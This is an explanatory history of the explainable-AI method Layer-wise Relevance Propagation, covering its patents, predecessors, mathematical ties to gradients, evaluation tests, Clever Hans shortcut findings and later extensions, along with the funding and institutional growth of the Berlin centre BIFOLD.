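Bach and colleagues acknowledged that they had no mathematical justification for dividing relevance in proportion to weighted activations. They also worried that relevance might reach a dead end in the lower layers and spread at random from there, because the method handles only one layer at a time.

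### The second patent application

TU Berlin and the Fraunhofer Society applied for a patent on the neural-network version (PCT/EP2015/056008) on 20 March 2015, ten months after the paper was submitted and almost four months before it was published. Filing before publication probably mattered, because European patent law normally requires that an invention not be public before the filing date. The US version, *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2018), names five inventors, everyone who wrote the LRP paper except Klauschen.

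The patent application, available from the Canadian Intellectual Property Office as *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), covers far more than photographs. It opens with the example of a bank's system that rejects a loan applicant without giving a reason. The inventors also describe applying the method to text and using it to highlight regions of interest in an image and to optimise a neural network. They seek to protect the backward pass itself, in which each neuron distributes the relevance it has received among its inputs by some distribution function. They state that it works for every network without loops.

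According to the European Patent Office's *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Network* (2021), their application led to patents in Russia in 2019; Canada, South Korea and Japan in 2020; Europe on 28 July 2021; China in 2022; and Brazil in 2023. For the United States, the office lists only the application, published in January 2018.

### Was LRP the first general method?

BIFOLD makes two overstated claims about LRP in *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, its page about ten years of explainable AI: that LRP is "the first general method for systematically explaining neural network decisions", and that it is the first systematic approach to the problem.

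The gradient method that Müller had earlier developed with Baehrens and colleagues works for any classifier. In 2010 Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko published another general method, which uses game theory and needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It works with any kind of model, though it is awkward for large images because it has to sample from an enormous number of possible inputs. The inventors of LRP described its novelty more carefully than BIFOLD did. In the patent application, they discuss earlier ways of explaining neural networks and present theirs as suiting more kinds of network, needing less computation, or both.

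Three papers from 2013 came closer to what the Berlin group did. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced activity backwards through networks trained on ImageNet. They kept one neuron's activation, set the others in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse. At each step they put signals back where the strongest inputs had been, removed negative values and applied the learned filters backwards. This produced a picture of the pattern that excited the neuron. They used such pictures to find faults in an existing network design, and the changes they made improved its accuracy.

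A pattern that excites a neuron may not matter for the decision. In one photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier depended most on a wheel. Zeiler and Fergus discovered this with a separate test, in which they moved a grey square across the image and recorded how the output changed. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped and the network predicted "tennis ball", because there was a ball in the picture. This test explains a single decision and works on any image classifier, but it requires running the network again for every position of the square, and the drops don't necessarily add up to the score.

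A month later Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel, citing Baehrens and colleagues for a similar technique. One backward pass gives a map for one image and one class. They also showed that the backward procedure of Zeiler and Fergus is almost the same calculation. The two differ at ReLU neurons, where the gradient blocks signals to neurons that were inactive, while Zeiler and Fergus's procedure blocks negative signals.

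Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to locate objects in ImageNet photographs, and entered the results in the 2013 contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but the winner, unlike them, had trained on the objects' positions. So a systematic, fast method for explaining a deep network's decision on one image existed before PLOS ONE received the LRP paper. However, it measured how sensitive the score was to each pixel and did not divide the score among the pixels.

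### The closest predecessor

A method that did divide up the score already existed, too. At a conference in Singapore in April 2013, Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting individual classifications of hierarchical networks*, presented what they called contribution propagation. Starting from the final classifier, it works backwards through the network:

C(i) = Σ_j C(i|j) · C(j)

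C(j) is the contribution of node j to the classification, and C(i|j) is the fraction of that contribution due to input i. The fractions for each node must add up to 1. Apart from the names, these are the equations that define LRP.

Landecker and colleagues make the same argument against gradients. If a classifier adds up two inputs, each with weight 2, then (3, −1) and (−1, 3) have the same score and the same gradient, although a different input is responsible for the score in each case. They took their notion of contribution from a 2006 paper by Brett Poulin and others and extended it to networks. The 2006 paper covered only classifiers that add up separate terms.

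They tested it on a four-layer network modelled on the visual system, with a linear SVM on top, which distinguished chairs from Dalmatians with 94% accuracy. Judging by eye, they counted 5 of the 60 test images that the network classified correctly even though the background seemed to contribute more than the object. They asked whether high scores on this popular dataset reflected object recognition or background cues, two years before the Berlin paper reported sky in its aeroplane heatmaps.

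*RUDDER* (2018), a paper on machine learning with delayed rewards, describes LRP as an extension of contribution propagation. This is fair mathematically but doubtful as history, because Bach and colleagues don't cite Landecker and colleagues, and the Berlin group's proportional rule for visual words presumably dates from September 2012 at the latest. The two groups may well have reached the idea independently. Landecker and colleagues do cite Baehrens and colleagues, as an example of the gradient approach they found inadequate.

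Unlike LRP, the method of Landecker and colleagues requires every fraction to lie between 0 and 1, so a node can't pass a negative share of a positive contribution to one of its inputs. Negative evidence arises only at the final classifier. LRP's basic rule can produce it at any neuron, which is necessary in ordinary networks, where many weights are negative. Landecker and colleagues also worked out fractions only for the two types of node in their network, one that measures the distance to a stored pattern and one that takes a maximum. They left convolutions, the weighted sums in most image networks, to future work.

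### How much of LRP is a gradient?

Bach and colleagues stressed that LRP differs from methods based on derivatives, but for the most common networks the difference turned out to be smaller than they thought. In *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues linked LRP to a much simpler calculation, which multiplies each input by its gradient. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) states that, without the changes for numerical stability, the original LRP rules match this product up to a scaling factor.

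For ReLU networks the proof takes a few lines. Let g_j be the derivative of the score with respect to neuron j's activation x_j, and suppose that R_j = x_j·g_j. This is true at the output, where the derivative is 1. An active ReLU neuron has x_j = z_j, so when the basic rule divides by z_j, the activation cancels:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i·w_ij / z_j) · x_j·g_j = x_i · Σ_j w_ij·g_j = x_i·g_i

Inactive neurons pass on no relevance, and the gradient through them is also zero, so the same relation holds in each layer down to the pixels. In the network with inputs 1 and 2, whose output simplifies to 5·x1, the gradients are 5 and 0. Multiplying them by the inputs gives 5 and 0, the same relevances as LRP.

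This weakens the flipping test as evidence for LRP specifically. The group ran it on a ReLU network, apparently with the unstabilised rule, so multiplying the gradient by the image would have given the same heatmaps. Also, to a first approximation, changing a pixel from x to −x lowers the score by 2·x·g, where g is the gradient. That is twice the pixel's relevance, so a steep fall is roughly what we would expect from the formula.

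*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows the equivalence only for networks whose nonlinear functions are all ReLUs. With tanh neurons, LRP in effect replaces the slope at the neuron's input with the average slope between zero and that input. At an input of 2, the slope is about 0.07 but the average slope is about 0.48. A strongly active neuron therefore keeps its relevance even when its gradient nearly vanishes. The alpha-beta rule doesn't reduce to the simple product either, because it weights positive and negative contributions differently. But *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review by Samek and others, connects a later LRP rule that favours positive contributions with the earlier procedure of Zeiler and Fergus.

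The Berlin group added a way to pass signed shares of a score through the ordinary neurons of a deep network, within a framework that also covered bag-of-words classifiers. None of the three 2013 papers did this. The group also proposed pixel flipping, which lets researchers compare heatmaps without deciding beforehand what a good one looks like. BIFOLD could fairly call LRP one of the first general methods for dividing a deep network's score among its inputs.

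### When did DARPA's programme start?

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, only planned its explainable AI programme in 2015, although BIFOLD also places the launch in that year, the same year as LRP. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues write in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by people involved in it, that DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and that the four years of research began in 2017. DARPA issued its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on 10 August 2016, with a deadline of 1 November. By then the LRP paper, which was submitted before 2015, had been in print for more than a year.

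## How did one method become a research programme?

When the LRP paper came out in July 2015, the Berlin group couldn't justify the method's rules mathematically. It hadn't compared its heatmaps with those of other methods, and its findings about sky, fur and hair were based on a few pictures. By the end of the year, it had posted a paper on each of these problems.

### Deriving a rule

Conservation alone isn't enough to choose between propagation rules. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two absurd heatmaps that satisfy it. One spreads the score evenly over all pixels, and the other puts all of it on the first pixel. Neither contains negative relevance, so both also meet the paper's stricter standard. The group therefore derives its rule from a Taylor expansion.

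A Taylor expansion of the whole network requires a second image with a score of zero, and a suitable one is hard to find. Deep Taylor decomposition instead uses a small expansion at each neuron. It treats the neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below. The expansion then requires nearby activations at which this function is zero, and these are much easier to find.

The simplest case is a network whose output is the sum of the activations in a single layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron has the activation x_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i·w_ij + b_j), with a bias b_j that is zero or negative. Because the output is a sum, each neuron's relevance R_j equals its activation.

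The next step divides R_j among the neuron's inputs. Suppose the inputs can't be negative, as when they come from ReLU neurons further down. Montavon and colleagues shrink all the inputs with positive weights by the same fraction t until the neuron's sum reaches zero. This always works, because once those inputs are at zero, only negative contributions and the bias are left. Let w⁺ stand for a weight if it is positive and for zero otherwise. Shrinking the inputs lowers the sum by t·Σ_h x_h·w_hj⁺, so the sum reaches zero when

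t = R_j / Σ_h x_h·w_hj⁺

Each of these inputs has moved by t·x_i. Multiplying this distance by the slope, which is the weight, gives the input's share:

R_i←j = w_ij⁺ · t · x_i = R_j · x_i·w_ij⁺ / Σ_h x_h·w_hj⁺

Inputs with negative weights haven't moved, so they receive no relevance. This is the z⁺ rule, which is the same as the alpha-beta rule from the LRP paper with α = 1 and β = 0.

Suppose a neuron computes 2·x1 − 0.5·x2, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and has a relevance of 1. Lowering x1 to 0.5 brings the sum to zero, so x1 receives 2·0.5 = 1 and x2 receives 0. The basic rule would give them 2 and −1.

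Other assumptions about the inputs lead to other rules. If the inputs can take any value, the nearest zero point is about (0.53, 2.12). The relevance then divides in proportion to the squared weights, which gives 0.94 to x1 and 0.06 to x2. Montavon and colleagues derive a third rule for pixels, whose values have a minimum and a maximum.

The group could now justify settings that it had previously chosen by rule of thumb, but the justification depends on two assumptions. The first is that a heatmap shouldn't contain negative relevance, so it can't show evidence against the decision. The original digit heatmaps could, and this was one of their attractions: a missing stroke could count against an 8. The second assumption is that an approximate function, which Montavon and colleagues call a relevance model, can replace the exact function that links a neuron's relevance to the activations below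 it. The derivation is exact for one layer of neurons, but in a deeper network nobody knows the exact function.

They tested deep Taylor decomposition on pairs of handwritten digits. One digit in each pair was always between 4 and 9, and a network with 400 hidden neurons had to output 100 if the other was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Sensitivity analysis assigned considerable relevance to the empty border of the image. An ordinary Taylor expansion from the nearest point where the output was zero lost a large part of the score. Deep Taylor decomposition conserved the score and assigned most of the relevance to the digit the network had to detect.

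### A test for heatmaps

Pixel flipping had worked on digits because their pixels are nearly all black or white. Samek, Binder and colleagues adapted it to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They divided each image into blocks of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the blocks with random colours in descending order of relevance. After 100 blocks they had replaced 15.7% of the image.

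They measured each heatmap by the average drop in the network's score over all the steps:

AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σ_k (f(x_0) − f(x_k)), for k from 0 to L

Here x_0 is the original image, x_k is the image after k replacements, and L is the number of replacements. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". If the score falls from 10 to 6 and then to 4 with one heatmap, the drops are 0, 4 and 6, and the average is about 3.3. If it falls only to 9 and then to 8 with another, the average is 1, so the first heatmap is the better guide to which blocks matter.

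The test used 5,040 photographs each from ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397. The last two collections consist of scenes such as rooms and landscapes. Samek and colleagues used two existing networks without retraining them and repeated the random replacements ten times. They compared LRP with sensitivity analysis, Zeiler and Fergus's backward procedure, and a random order.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, and Zeiler and Fergus's procedure came second. The epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule. On SUN397, sensitivity analysis did worse than the random order. The network was trained on MIT Places, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients were unreliable on images from another dataset. The LRP heatmaps were also less noisy. As JPEG files, they averaged 13 to 14 kilobytes, compared with 22 to 25 for sensitivity analysis.

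This was a much better test than the one in the LRP paper, but it left out an important comparison with the product of gradient and input, which for ReLU networks nearly equals the basic LRP rule. LRP had beaten two older methods, one of which measures something different, and it was still unclear whether its special rules were worth the added complexity. Photographs with patches of random colour are also unlike anything in the training data, so the strangeness of the patches may have caused some of the drop.

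### Do some rules ignore the last layers?

Some LRP rules did worse on another test, proposed by Julius Adebayo and others in 2018, which replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output, and checks whether the heatmap changes. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, at Freie Universität Berlin, applied it to LRP in *When Explanations Lie* (2019) and found that heatmaps made with the z⁺ rule hardly changed. They proved that this happens because the rule never passes on negative shares, and a long series of purely positive divisions loses the information about where the relevance started. Suppose one neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first of two neurons below it and 30% to the second, while its neighbour passes on 40% and 60%. Starting from one neuron instead of the other changes the first lower neuron's share by 30 percentage points after one layer, by 9 after two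 layers with the same fractions, and by about 0.2 after five. On VGG-16, a standard image network, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical. The popular setting of α = 2 and β = 1 had the same problem, but the basic rule didn't, because it keeps negative relevance and behaves like a gradient.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replied for the LRP group that the randomisation test favours noisy heatmaps. Two heatmaps of pure noise have nothing in common, so a method that produced only noise would get an excellent score, and gradient heatmaps are noisy. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower layers unchanged, so a region that strongly excites the lower layers will probably still contribute most to the output, and a feature that they ignore can't become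 relevant. Binder and colleagues also filled the gap in the 2015 comparison. They covered parts of ImageNet photographs with blurred patches, and several versions of LRP clearly did better than the gradient times the input. They accept randomisation as a yes-or-no check on whether a heatmap depends on the weights, but not as a way to rank methods.

The reply is convincing about the ranking, but it doesn't explain the cat and the spaniel, a result Sixt and colleagues got from a trained network with none of its weights randomised. Their proof also counts against the assumption in deep Taylor decomposition that relevance should never be negative. A common remedy is to use the basic rule near the output and the alpha-beta rule further down. Sixt and colleagues found that this made VGG-16's heatmaps respond to the upper layers again, but only whole regions became brighter or darker, and the detail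 within them stayed the same. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such heatmaps show which information in the input the network used, and that people should stop reading them as scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting explanations, still lists failed randomisation tests as a typical risk of modified backward rules.

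### A watermark on the horses

The third paper of 2015 used LRP to compare two classifiers. The newer one was a deep network. The older one was a Fisher vector classifier, a refinement of the bag-of-words image classifier that also records how far local features deviate from the typical patterns. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2016, tested both on photographs in 20 categories from the 2007 round of the PASCAL VOC contest. The table gives each classifier's average precision:

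| Category | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean of all 20 | 60.0% | 72.1% |

From these figures, the two classifiers seem about equally good at recognising horses, but their heatmaps differed. The deep network's relevance lay on the horse, while nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's lay on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner of the picture. When the group removed the tag, the deep network still recognised the horse, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap changed completely.

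The Fisher vector classifier had a similar problem with boats. It relied on the water below them, so it would probably fail on a boat in a dry dock. To measure this reliance on background over many images, Bach and colleagues divided the average relevance outside the box drawn around an object by the average relevance inside it. The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector classifier, and especially high for boats and aeroplanes. The LRP paper had suggested from a few pictures that blue sky counted as evidence for an aeroplane, and the ratio now quantified this use of background.

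Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues returned to the horse pictures in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Nature Communications, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. A Clever Hans predictor likewise gives right answers for a wrong reason. The group found the tag on about 20% of the horse pictures in the collection, usually at the bottom or bottom left. Researchers had used these pictures as a benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tag.

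Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a picture of a horse, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the classifier answered "horse". This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because they changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. But they used selected pictures and don't report how often such edits change the classifier's answer. The tag also can't explain all of the classifier's success, since four out of five horse pictures don't have one. Many of those show riding tournaments, where the classifier relied on hurdles and other obstacles.

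### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

The group had found the tag by looking at heatmaps one by one, which is impractical for a large dataset. Its 2019 paper therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a way to sort heatmaps into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture in a category.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities.
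4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates clearly separated groups, and inspect those groups.

For the horses, SpRAy found four groups. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two it lay on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. Someone still has to look at each group and recognise what it shows. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy's summary needs no human interaction, but elsewhere they call the method semi-automated, which is more accurate.

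The horses were also an easy case for SpRAy because the group already knew about the tag. A discovery about aeroplanes is better evidence for the method. The deep network, which had seemed the more sensible of the two classifiers, accepted only square pictures, so the group had filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the edge. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them as a sign of an aeroplane. The group had missed this when it inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. Filling the strips differently strongly affected the network's output.

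The paper also covers networks that play Atari games. In Pinball, a network learned to nudge the table so that the ball kept passing over a scoring switch. The heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the group took 200 snapshots of each of six networks during training. Relevance shifted first to the ball, then to the paddle, and after about 40 to 50 rounds of training to the tunnels at the sides of the wall, which are essential for a high score. Sensitivity analysis didn't mark the tunnels.

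Lapuschkin and colleagues chose two image classifiers and a few game-playing networks because these cases were instructive, so their study can't show how many AI systems cheat. That would take a representative sample of systems in use. The press nonetheless cited the study in headlines claiming that half of all AI systems cheat. The paper's 20% is the share of horse pictures in a single dataset that have a tag.

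The name "Clever Hans" caught on anyway. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses it as an established term for models that learn shortcuts from their training data.

### Text, recurrent networks and clusters

LRP's rules were made for neurons that add up weighted inputs. Recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, often multiply as well. In the common LSTM type, a gate multiplies a signal by a value between 0 and 1, and the original rules don't define how to divide relevance between the two. Leila Arras, Montavon, Müller and Samek proposed in 2017 to give all of it to the signal. They applied this to a network that rated the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, where it did better than a gradient-based method.

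Clustering was harder, because there was no network to send relevance through. A clustering algorithm sorts unlabelled data into groups, and the popular k-means algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. Jacob Kauffmann, Müller, Montavon and others found that one can rewrite such a model as a neural network without retraining anything. For a point x in the cluster with centre m_c, the strength of the assignment is

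f(x) = min over k ≠ c of (‖x − m_k‖² − ‖x − m_c‖²)

A cluster's score is how much farther a point x is from the nearest rival centre than from the cluster's own centre, in squared distance. When the squares are expanded, the x² terms cancel, and each difference becomes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The model is therefore a layer of linear neurons followed by a minimum, and relevance can pass through both.

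For centres at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and a point at (1, 3), the squared distances are 10 and 18, so the score is 8. The score simplifies to 16 − 8·x1, so the second feature has no influence on the assignment, although the point is far from both centres in that direction. The main result is the rewriting, which extended LRP to models that nobody had trained as neural networks, including some that detect anomalies, where researchers have since found Clever Hans behaviour too.

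### From "where" to "what"

A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are, but often not which features the network responded to there. If the heatmap marks the eyes in a portrait, a network that estimates age may have responded to wrinkles, the size of the irises or the eyebrows. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues separate these possibilities in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2023.

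Concept Relevance Propagation starts like ordinary LRP, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of every neuron to zero except the ones under study, and passes only their share down to the pixels. In the two-input network that simplified to 5·x1, for example, passing back only one hidden neuron's share would give the second input a relevance of 2 or −2, depending on the neuron. Ordinary LRP adds these values and gets zero. In an image network, Achtibat and colleagues isolate channels in the same way. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the picture.

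The user still has to find out which pattern a channel detects. The usual way is to collect the pictures that activate it most strongly, but a channel can be active without affecting the decision. Achtibat and colleagues instead collect the pictures in which the channel receives the most relevance. In one network, four channels responded to buttons. On a photograph of a laptop, the channel for keyboard layouts counted in favour of "laptop" and two channels for round buttons counted against it, although their activations looked much alike.

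The group used this method to find another watermark, this time in ImageNet. One channel of a VGG-16 network detected thin white writing across pictures and helped the network recognise safes, whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same channel also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spiders' webs, where it was useful, so deleting it could harm the network's performance on those categories. An ordinary heatmap would have marked the watermark on a single picture, but it couldn't have shown that several categories shared the detector.

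Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped people. They trained one network to rely on a black border around pictures and another to ignore it. Participants saw explanations and had to judge whether the border had influenced the decision:

| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
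| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. Concept Relevance Propagation also did significantly better than ordinary LRP. The result is a warning about heatmaps in general, since participants with Integrated Gradients, a popular gradient-based method, were the most confident but did little better than chance. However, participants rated the new explanations as the least clear of all. They also knew which flaw to look for, whereas in practice the difficulty is usually that nobody knows about the watermark yet.

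### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have attention layers, which let each word draw information from other words. An attention layer multiplies a value taken from a word by a weight, and both depend on the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early adaptation of LRP to transformers, used it to measure the importance of attention heads, the parallel units within such a layer, but didn't trace relevance back to the words. Ameen Ali, Montavon, Müller and others extended LRP to transformers more fully in 2022, but *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations left out the ordinary neural layers between the attention layers.

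AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Lapuschkin, Samek and others presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, has rules for all of these parts. The product of weight and value in the attention layer shows why special rules are necessary. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, and their product, 2, has a relevance of 2. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, which doubles the total. Ali and colleagues treated the weight as a constant and gave all the relevance to the value. This conserves relevance but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the weight and the value.

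The group tested AttnLRP on language models such as LLaMA 2 and Mixtral and on vision transformers, and found its explanations more faithful than those of competing methods. Each explanation takes roughly as much computing as one backward pass, whereas removing words one at a time requires running the model again for every word.

Splitting relevance equally between the two factors of a product has a drawback, though, because the shares depend on how the multiplication is grouped. A model can multiply three numbers as (a·b)·c or as a·(b·c) and get the same result. In the first case, c receives half of the relevance and a receives a quarter, while in the second these shares are swapped. Outside researchers have raised other doubts. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where LRP disagrees with the effect of removing a word. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues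 that the rules for transformers lack a way to credit the position of a word. Deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to settle which rule is right, but the question has come back with each new type of network.

### Searching inside a model

With Concept Relevance Propagation, a person has to look at the example pictures and name each channel, which takes too long for a network with thousands of channels. Maximilian Dreyer, Lapuschkin, Samek and others addressed this with SemanticLens, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025. They collect typical example pictures for each neuron and process them with a model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and text as points in the same space. This gives each neuron a position in that space. A user can then type "watermark" and get a list of the neurons whose examples lie closest to the word.

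The main result of SemanticLens is that its searches can check a model against a list of requirements, such as whether a skin cancer classifier uses the features dermatologists look for. The searches also found neurons that relied on spurious features, and the training images responsible. But the neurons' names come from CLIP, which may not know the concepts of a specialised field, so the names can be unreliable there. SemanticLens also differs greatly from the 2015 method, since it catalogues what a whole model has learned.

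Other researchers have been making LRP easier to apply to new models. Programmers used to write a rule for every type of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which works on the record of elementary operations that standard software keeps for computing gradients. It goes through this record backwards and processes each operation only after all the relevance from later operations has arrived, so it works without advance information about the network's design.

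Work from 2026 uses relevance for purposes other than heatmaps. *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, from Kyungpook National University in South Korea, attributes a model's output to its internal components, which helps researchers find the parts responsible for a certain behaviour. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* applies the AttnLRP rules to transformers that forecast time series. It averages the size of each input's relevance over many forecasts and treats the result as a clue to which series influence which.

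The second use is more ambitious because it draws conclusions about the world from a method for explaining models. A network that forecasts storms may rely heavily on a barometer, and LRP would correctly give the barometer high relevance, but barometers don't cause storms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this kind of causal reading as a common error in using such methods. A causal reading can be justified only with further assumptions, such as that the data include every important common cause.

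## Who paid, and how did the institutions grow?

Judging by their names, none of the grants behind the 2015 paper was for explainability. Bach and colleagues declare their funding author by author:

| Author | Source of the money | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Bach | PROSEC project | Probably computer security |
| Alexander Binder | Federal economics ministry | Image classification (THESEUS) |
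| Grégoire Montavon | TU Berlin | A post in Müller's group |
| Frederick Klauschen | Human Frontier Science Program | Life sciences |
| Klaus-Robert Müller | Federal economics ministry | Image classification (THESEUS) |
| | Federal research ministry | Berlin Big Data Center |
| | National Research Foundation of Korea | Brain Korea 21 |
| Wojciech Samek | Federal research ministry | Brain-computer interfaces |

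The economics ministry's grant came closest to the paper's subject, since THESEUS had also paid for the group's earlier photo classifiers.

Two of the funding sources were outside Germany's research system. Brain Korea 21 (BK21) is a government programme that supports graduate schools and research at Korean universities, and Müller had a second post at Korea University in Seoul. The Human Frontier Science Program is an international organisation that funds research on living organisms, often by teams from several countries.

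Müller's money from the Berlin Big Data Center (BBDC) probably came too late for the first version of the paper. Federal funding for the centre began in 2014, and its second phase at HHI began in October 2018. If the first phase lasted four years, it started in autumn 2014, months after the group submitted the manuscript, and the centre would have supported only the revision.

Bach and colleagues give no funding amounts. Most of the cost must have been salaries, because the group used public image collections and a network it downloaded for free.

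The German government paid for much of LRP without having asked for it, through grants for other subjects. This was possible because grants mainly pay for people's time. Samek's grant was for brain-computer interfaces and Klauschen's was for the life sciences, and both fields gave them reasons to want classifiers explained. Bach and colleagues state that the funders had no role in designing the study, which is a standard declaration in PLOS ONE but easy to believe given the subjects of the grants.

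### Two centres become one

The federal research ministry began funding the BBDC in 2014 and another centre at TU Berlin, the Berlin Center for Machine Learning (BZML), in 2018, according to TU Berlin's *Multi-million funding for AI research “made in Berlin”* (2022). Both centres ran on project funding, and HHI took part in both. Fraunhofer HHI's *Projects* lists the BZML from August 2018 to July 2022 and the second phase of the BBDC from October 2018 to September 2021, so some of the centres' money presumably reached Samek's group.

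On 15 January 2020, the federal research ministry, the state of Berlin and TU Berlin announced that the two centres would merge into BIFOLD. According to TU Berlin's *KI-Leuchtturm in Berlin* ("AI beacon in Berlin", 2020), the ministry added €18 million to its existing funding, which brought BIFOLD's federal funding for 2019 to 2022 to over €32 million. The two centres must therefore already have been due more than €14 million for those years.

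The increase was part of the federal government's AI strategy. The government doubled the €64 million it had planned to spend on its university AI centres between 2019 and 2022. BIFOLD received about a quarter of the new total, which is a large share, but it replaced two of the country's six centres, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *New AI institute BIFOLD* (2020). Besides TU Berlin, BIFOLD included the city's other two large universities, Charité, and the universities of Potsdam and Braunschweig.

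Berlin contributed eight new AI professorships at TU Berlin and Freie Universität Berlin, for which the state budget at the time already contained €3.5 million. Professorships matter more to a research school than this sum suggests, because a professor can take on new students for decades, while project money pays a doctoral student for a few years. However, the professorships were for AI in general, and it is unclear how many went to people who work on explainability.

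By then explainability had become a political argument for the centre. Anja Karliczek, the federal research minister at the time, said that BIFOLD would also focus on ethics and on the transparency and explainability of AI systems. She added that this distinguished Germany from AI research locations on other continents. The comparison was unfair to the United States, where research in DARPA's explainable AI programme had begun in 2017. BIFOLD's three official goals were much broader than explainability: research on big data and machine learning, technology for science, business and society, and the training of AI specialists. The €32 million was for all of this, and the share spent on explanation research is unknown.

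### Did the merger happen in 2019 or 2020?

Accounts of BIFOLD's history give both 2019 and 2020 as its starting year. Its federal budget covers 2019 to 2022, but the public announcement came in January 2020, and HHI dates its BIFOLD project from that month. In a 2022 announcement, TU Berlin also dated BIFOLD's emergence to 2020.

BIFOLD was announced in January 2020, with funding counted from 2019, but the two projects it absorbed continued after the merger. HHI lists the BBDC as running until September 2021 and the BZML until July 2022. The ministry seems to have left the existing grants in place and added new money under a common name.

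### Permanent funding from 2022

BIFOLD at first depended on temporary grants. Since 1 July 2022, it has received €22 million a year in institutional funding, half from the federal government and half from the state of Berlin.

German universities are the responsibility of the states, so the federal government needs an agreement with the states before it can support a university centre permanently. On 13 November 2020 it reached one with Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria, Berlin, North Rhine-Westphalia and Saxony in the Joint Science Conference, where the federal and state governments coordinate research funding. Under the agreement, the federal government pays half of each centre's budget and the centre's home state pays the other half. Berlin therefore has to find €11 million a year for BIFOLD, which the federal government matches.

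A committee of federal and state representatives set the permanent funding amounts on 17 December 2021, after a scientific review. The five centres share €100 million a year. From 2023, each was to receive between €19.2 million and €22 million, with BIFOLD at the top of the range. The agreement doesn't cover the sixth national centre, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which isn't part of a university.

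The new funding was a large increase. The federal government's contribution to BIFOLD rose from an average of just over €8 million a year during the project years to €11 million, so most of the increase came from Berlin, which had previously funded the professorships.

A permanent yearly budget also lets an institute plan beyond a single doctorate and keep experienced staff between projects. With temporary funding, the BZML could offer a young researcher a contract only until 2022, unless another grant followed.

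None of these figures is a budget for explainable AI, which is only one of BIFOLD's subjects. If BIFOLD divided its €22 million a year equally among its 14 research groups, each would get about €1.6 million, but there is no reason to think it does. According to BIFOLD's *More AI for Berlin*, more than 160 doctoral candidates and 420 master's students trained in the predecessor projects, but only some of them can have worked on explanations.

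### From a group in the video department to a department of its own

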